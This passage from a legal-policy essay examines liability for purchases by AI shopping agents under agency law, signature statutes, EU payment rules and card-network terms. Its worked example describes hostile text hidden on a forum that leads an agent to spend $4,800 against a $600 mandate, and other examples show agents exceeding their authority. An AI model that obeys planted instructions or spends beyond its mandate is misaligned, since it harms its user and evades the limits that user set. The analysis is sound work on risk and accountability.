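The dispute has since moved towards contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told customers in a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted.

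### How far software resembles a human agent

Treating software as a tool is usually bad for its user, because a tool can't exceed its authority. Agency law gives more protection to principals, the people or companies that agents act for. If an employee exceeds a spending limit, for example, the employer may not have to pay. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, says that a computer program can't be a legal agent. Courts could still borrow the rules for human agents, though each fits software imperfectly.

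Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said and done. In another of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for a hotel room in New York City for a conference in lower Manhattan, and the agent books a cheaper one in Queens. A court could ask a human assistant what he believed and why he hadn't checked the address. It can't question software in the same way, but it could ask how a reasonable assistant would have understood the request. Baker McKenzie would also look at the permissions and credentials the agent received. These are weaker evidence, because a card number lets the agent book a room but doesn't show which hotel the user wanted.

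Apparent authority depends on what the principal led the shop to believe. A shop may reasonably think that an employee who comes in every week with the company's card has permission to use it. But an AI agent that uses a customer's account without identifying itself looks like the customer, so the shop has no belief about an agent's authority. The customer may also have done nothing to create such a belief, which is why the supplier lost its case against Crocker, the Australian director. Deliberately connecting an agent to an account is stronger evidence of apparent authority than Crocker's unchanged password, but only if the shop can tell that the customer connected it.

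Ratification, or later approval, also failed in Crocker's case because he didn't know the important facts. A traveller who sees that the hotel is in Queens and stays there anyway does know them, and has probably ratified the booking. Approval is harder to infer from silence if an agent makes 80 small purchases a month and summarises them as "household supplies ordered". The agent may have read every seller's terms, and a human agent's knowledge normally counts as the principal's. If courts applied that rule to software, users could ratify terms that no person had ever seen.

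The analogy between AI tools and human agents is weakest when an action was neither authorized nor ratified. A human agent who falsely claims to have permission may have to compensate the third party personally. Proskauer points out that AI tools can't be liable this way because they aren't legal persons, so the loss must fall on the shop, the user or the provider.

The tool rule is reasonable when a shop cannot know the user's limits, since the user chose the agent and can restrict its spending. It is much less reasonable when the shop knew about the limit and took the order anyway. Article 8 of the Model Law is a sensible compromise because it treats the two situations differently.

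### What a signed record adds

Most of these rules identify a responsible person without any signature. Moffatt had a screenshot of his chat, and the airline didn't deny what its chatbot had said. In *Quoine*, everyone knew which programs had traded and for whom. Signing these records would have made little difference, because the arguments were about knowledge, carelessness and the meaning of the contract.

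A signature is more useful when a customer denies that the agent was hers. Under the Arizona text, a shop has to connect an unfamiliar program to a particular person, and a valid delegation token signed with her key is good evidence for that. She can still say that somebody stole the key, which raises the older disputes about key holders again.

A signed mandate can also protect the user by showing what the shop knew. Suppose the agent in the running-shoe example had to present a mandate with a $100 limit before ordering, and the shop accepted an order for £250. The shop could hardly claim that the user had led it to believe the agent could spend that much. If Article 8 applied, the mandate would also help prove that the shop should have known the purchase was unexpected. An unsigned message could give the same warning, but the shop might later deny receiving it or claim the limit was higher.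 The user would therefore want the shop's signed receipt to refer to the mandate.

Under California's statute, dated and signed logs could help prove that harm was foreseeable. A developer with records of 12 earlier cases in which its agent deleted the wrong files will struggle to argue that the thirteenth was unforeseeable. The customer would have to obtain those records from the developer.

A signed ID might make it harder for users to access websites through an agent. One of Amazon's complaints about Muse is that it doesn't identify itself while browsing. A signed ID would address that complaint, but it would also let Amazon recognise and block the agent more reliably.

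A signature could have its greatest legal effect through a contract. Article 7 of the Model Law gives priority to a procedure the parties have agreed on, and its guide accepts that they can agree by joining a platform whose rules set the procedure. A marketplace could therefore include a term that every order with a valid agent signature counts as the account holder's, even if nobody can show how the agent came to place it. An agreed security procedure can similarly bind a business to a bank transfer it never authorised. Consumer law might limit such a term, and Article 8 could still excuse an obvious mistake unless the marketplace's rules excluded that protection.

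## One disputed agent purchase under six liability rules

In this invented case, Alice tells her agent to book a flight from Boston to Lisbon for less than $600, and signs a mandate that contains the same instruction. While comparing fares, the agent opens a travel forum where a stranger has hidden text telling AI agents to buy a particular business-class ticket at any price. The agent buys it from an airline for $4,800. The ticket is nonrefundable and for a week when Alice can't travel, so she wants all her money back.

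Every signature verifies. Alice signed the mandate, the agent signed the order with its own key, and the airline signed a receipt for $4,800. The airline's software confirmed that the agent had a valid mandate but didn't receive the mandate's text, so nobody compared the price with the $600 limit. Nobody can find the stranger, so the loss must fall on Alice, the airline, the bank that issued her card, or the operator, meaning the company that supplies and runs the agent.

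### Starting from the signature

Utah's old Act presumed that a certified signature belonged to the key holder and that the signer meant to sign. It fits this case only by analogy, because Utah repealed it in 2006 and its drafters had people's own keys in mind. If a licensed authority had certified the agent's key in Alice's name, the airline would only have to show that the signature verified. Alice could produce the mandate and a saved copy of the forum page, but these show that her agent went wrong, not that anyone forged a signature. Her duty of care wouldn't matter much, since it concerned control of the key and nobody stole the key. She would probably bear the $4,800, and would then stop using agents or give hers a card with a low limit.

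Section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act could apply directly to this sale, and the airline would then have to prove that the purchase was Alice's act. That burden helps Alice much less than it would if she denied having an agent, because she admits the agent is hers and disputes only its authority. The mandate proves that she never allowed it to spend $4,800, so the airline would argue that she gave it apparent authority by equipping it with a valid mandate whose limit the airline couldn't see. A court would probably accept this argument, though it might ask why the airline hadn't requested the limit. If the court remained unsure, the airline would lose, and it would start requesting limits before taking orders from agents.

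### Starting from the payment

The EU payment rule would apply if Alice and her bank were in the EU. The bank would have to prove that Alice authorised the payment, and its authentication record alone might not be enough. She never approved a price of $4,800, so the bank would probably have to refund all of it. The bank could argue that she consented in advance to whatever her agent paid. But Article 76 of the directive lets a customer reclaim even an authorised card payment within eight weeks if she didn't approve an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. A bank facing such refunds would insist that customers approve the exact price.

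Norway's caps fit this case less well, because they protect people whose electronic ID someone else misuses for a financial service. If a court treated the airline like a lender, the airline would need strong proof that Alice had agreed to the price, and the mandate shows that she hadn't. She would then owe at most NOK 12,000 (about €1,000), even if she had been grossly negligent, and the airline would bear the rest. The analogy is weakest on permission, because Alice deliberately let the agent buy things for her. If that bound her to the contract, the cap on damages wouldn't help her.

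Article 4A covers business transfers, so suppose that Alice's company had paid the airline from its bank account. The bank would have to prove that it followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the company had agreed to. The most useful evidence would be the bank's record of what it checked and what the company usually paid. A procedure that verifies a signature but ignores a price eight times the limit looks unreasonable, at least if similar banks check prices. The bank would then bear the loss. If the company had refused a price check in writing, the company would probably bear the loss, because the attack came through its agent. Either way, the bank would start offering price checks and collecting signed refusals.

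### Starting from the agent

The operator would pay under a rule that makes deployers liable for whatever their agents do. This goes further than California's statute, which only stops a company from blaming the AI's autonomy. Alice would have to prove that the operator's agent made the purchase and that she lost $4,800. The agent's signature and the airline's receipt would prove both, and she wouldn't need to explain why the agent did it. The operator would have a reason to screen web pages, cap spending and ask before making unusual payments. It would also raise its fees and have to watch for customers who plant hostile text themselves to get out of a purchase they regret.

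| Rule | Who must prove what | Most useful record | Who probably bears the $4,800 | What that party would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah Act (by analogy) | Alice must rebut the presumption that she signed | Mandate and saved forum page | Alice | Use agents less, or with a low-limit card |
| Uniform Act, section 9 | The airline must prove that the purchase was Alice's act | Mandate, and the check the airline made | Alice, unless the court doubts the agent's authority | Set limits that sellers can see |
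| EU payment rule | The bank must prove authentication, and more to show that Alice authorised the payment | Mandate and authentication record | Bank | Require approval of the exact price |
| Norway's caps (by analogy) | The airline must prove that Alice agreed to the price | Mandate | Airline, less at most NOK 12,000 if Alice was grossly negligent | Check limits before selling |
| Article 4A (by analogy) | The bank must prove that it followed a reasonable procedure | The bank's log of its checks | Bank, unless the customer refused a price check | Offer price checks and record refusals |
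| Deployer answers (stricter than current law) | Alice must prove that the operator's agent caused her loss | Agent's signature and airline's receipt | Operator | Screen pages, cap spending, raise fees |

The operator is best able to prevent this kind of loss, because it can see the pages its agent reads and change how the agent responds. The bank can't see the pages, but it can stop a payment that exceeds a limit. Alice can do little beyond setting that limit, which she had already done. The Utah rule therefore puts the loss on Alice, who is the least able of the three to prevent another like it.

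It might also discourage people from using agents. In a survey reported in Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, 45% of consumers were ready to let an agent complete a purchase, and 50% said fraud protections would make them trust it more. Worldpay processes payments and would benefit from more of them, and survey answers may not match what people do. But the result gives operators some commercial reason to accept liability before a law requires it.

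### Changing one fact at a time

If the bank had enforced the $600 limit, the payment would have failed and none of the six rules would be needed. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects its users eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods. An agent can still choose badly within those limits. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* repeats an example from lawyers at Goodwin in which an agent books a flight on the right route, within budget and from an approved seller, but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs, recheck her bags and make her connection. Hostile text could steer Alice's agent to a ticket like that for $599. Her loss would be an eighth as large, but she would find it much harder to prove that the agent had disobeyed her.

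Now suppose Alice had clicked "approve". In ChatGPT Wallet, for example, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa*, 2026). If the screen showed $4,800, Alice would probably lose under both signature rules, and her EU bank could show that she had approved the exact amount. Under the deployer rule, the operator could ask a court to reduce her compensation because she had been careless. If the screen showed $480 and the airline charged $4,800, the record of her approval would be her best evidence.

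If only the operator has the agent's log, how hard Alice's case is depends on what she must prove. The mandate and receipt show that the agent overspent, but she needs the log to prove that hostile text caused it, particularly if the forum has deleted the post. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that current protocols sign the transaction but not the decision behind it, and that only the agent's own record shows the terms it saw. The missing log matters most under Utah's presumption, where Alice has to explain away a valid signature, and least under the strict deployer rule. A court could order the operator to produce the log and, if the operator refused, assume that its contents were unfavorable to the operator.

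The deployer rule is less useful if the operator can't pay, and this risk grows when the same forum post misleads many agents. Suppose the post diverts 1,000 bookings at $4,800 each, a total of $4.8 million, and the operator has $1 million. Each customer would get back $1,000 and lose $3,800. Compulsory insurance, or a bond like the one Utah required from certification authorities, would make the deployer rule more useful. The EU payment rule is safer for Alice, since a bank is more likely than a new software company to have the money.

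### What the card networks offer

Alice would probably complain to her card issuer before she considered suing. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an optimistic account of this route, because a financial institution can often reverse a purchase through a chargeback if the customer believes the agent exceeded its authority. The card networks' newer terms make the result less certain.

Visa's rules of October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if she had made the payment herself, according to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026). They also require the agent to buy only within the criteria she set. Alice's operator broke that requirement, and Visa could remove the operator from the programme, but this wouldn't get Alice a refund. The order confirmation, which must stay available for at least 120 days, would preserve the price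 but not the forum post. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* argues that resolving such cases takes evidence the dispute system doesn't yet collect, such as how the agent interpreted its limits.

Visa has no separate procedure for disputes about agents, so the outcome depends largely on how Alice describes the problem. Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to merchants, describes the usual results. If Alice says she never authorised the payment, the issuer typically bears the loss when the agent paid through a network programme with verified credentials, and the airline typically bears it when the agent typed in her card number. If she accepts that her agent acted but objects to what it bought, the airline loses unless it can show that the order matched both its listing and her mandate. The $4,800 ticket matched the listing but not the mandate, so the airline might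 lose even though Visa holds Alice responsible for her agent. Visa doesn't say how an issuer should reconcile the two.

Disputes hurt sellers beyond the cost of the refunds. In one of Chargeflow's hypothetical calculations, customers dispute 0.6% of a seller's ordinary orders and 6% of its agent orders. If agents place 20% of the orders, the overall rate is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.6% = 1.68%, above the 1.5% ratio at which Visa can start to monitor large sellers in several regions. An airline in that position might refuse orders from agents.

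American Express has promised the most generous terms. According to *The next generation of commerce*, the company will in future cover a purchase that deviates from the instruction the customer authenticated, if a registered agent sent American Express that instruction. Alice would first have to try to return the ticket, and could then claim the full $4,800. A limit such as "less than $600" is easy to verify, but the company may reject claims based on subjective instructions such as "best". Customers would not have this protection if the agent's operator failed to send the instruction.

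Luke Gebb, an American Express executive, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the company would back both the customer and the merchant when only the agent made a mistake. The airline would then keep its money too. This protection is close to insurance, and it would give American Express a reason to register only careful operators. But it isn't available yet, and the company can change the terms at any time. Mastercard's public processing rules don't mention agents, according to a law firm analysis that Chargeflow cites, and Mastercard's *Agentic commerce standards* acknowledges that protocols and rules need more work.

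### Proposals for sharing or preventing the loss

*Acting with AI* (2026) suggests a milder version of the deployer rule. In its example, a user asks an agent to arrange meetings and speaking opportunities at Davos, and the agent agrees to a five-figure sponsorship. The user would be liable only if he had controlled or knowingly approved the means the agent used. The developer, toolmaker or deployer might be liable if it had let the agent make such commitments without spending caps, limits on its authority or a request for confirmation. Alice stated a price and approved nothing above it, so the operator would probably be at fault. This version rewards an operator that builds a working cap, whereas the strict rule makes it pay for any loss that gets past the cap. But the court would have to examine the agent's messages, payment terms and warnings, so it would again matter who holds the log.

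*TessPay* (2026) would instead lock the customer's money under terms she had approved and release it only on cryptographic proof that the agent had completed the task. With $600 locked, the airline could not have received $4,800. The arrangement is harder to apply to the flight with the impossible connection, because a valid ticket would count as proof unless Alice had specified the connection time.

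EU lawmakers are also considering rules on confirmation. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, includes an article on agents that make contracts for consumers. As Chargeflow describes it, the consumer would choose at first use whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet limits such as a maximum price, or none. An operator with a conflict of interest would have to disclose the conflict and get the consumer's confirmation. A setting that required confirmation above $600 would have stopped Alice's purchase, but the proposal doesn't include a rule on who bears the loss when a purchase gets through. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

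### When a dispute is worth fighting

Suppose that Alice's card issuer rejects her claim and she considers suing. A technical expert would charge $6,000 to examine the log and show that hostile text diverted the agent. Without the expert she has a 30% chance of winning, and with the expert 70%. If $S$ is the sum at stake, $C$ the expert's fee, and $p$ and $q$ her chances without and with the expert, hiring one is worthwhile only if

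$$(q-p)\times S > C$$

For Alice, the expert would be worth 0.4 × $4,800, or $1,920, which is much less than the fee. At these odds, the expert would be worth the fee only if more than $15,000 were at stake. For a $29 shirt, the expert would be worth $11.60. If the loser had to reimburse the winner's costs, Alice could recover the fee by winning, but she would owe the other side's costs if she lost.

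The airline can contest a chargeback much more cheaply. Chargeflow charges 25% of what it recovers and nothing if it fails, so an airline that won back $4,800 would keep $3,600 and pay nothing upfront. The airline can therefore afford to contest weak cases as well as strong ones.

Victims of the same attack could share an expert. If four people in Alice's position split the fee, each would pay $1,500, which is less than the $1,920 the evidence would add to each person's expected recovery. To find one another, they would need to know that the same forum post had misled their agents, and the operator may be the only one with the logs to prove it. Under the strict deployer rule, Alice would not need the expert, because the operator would owe her the $4,800 regardless of what had misled its agent.
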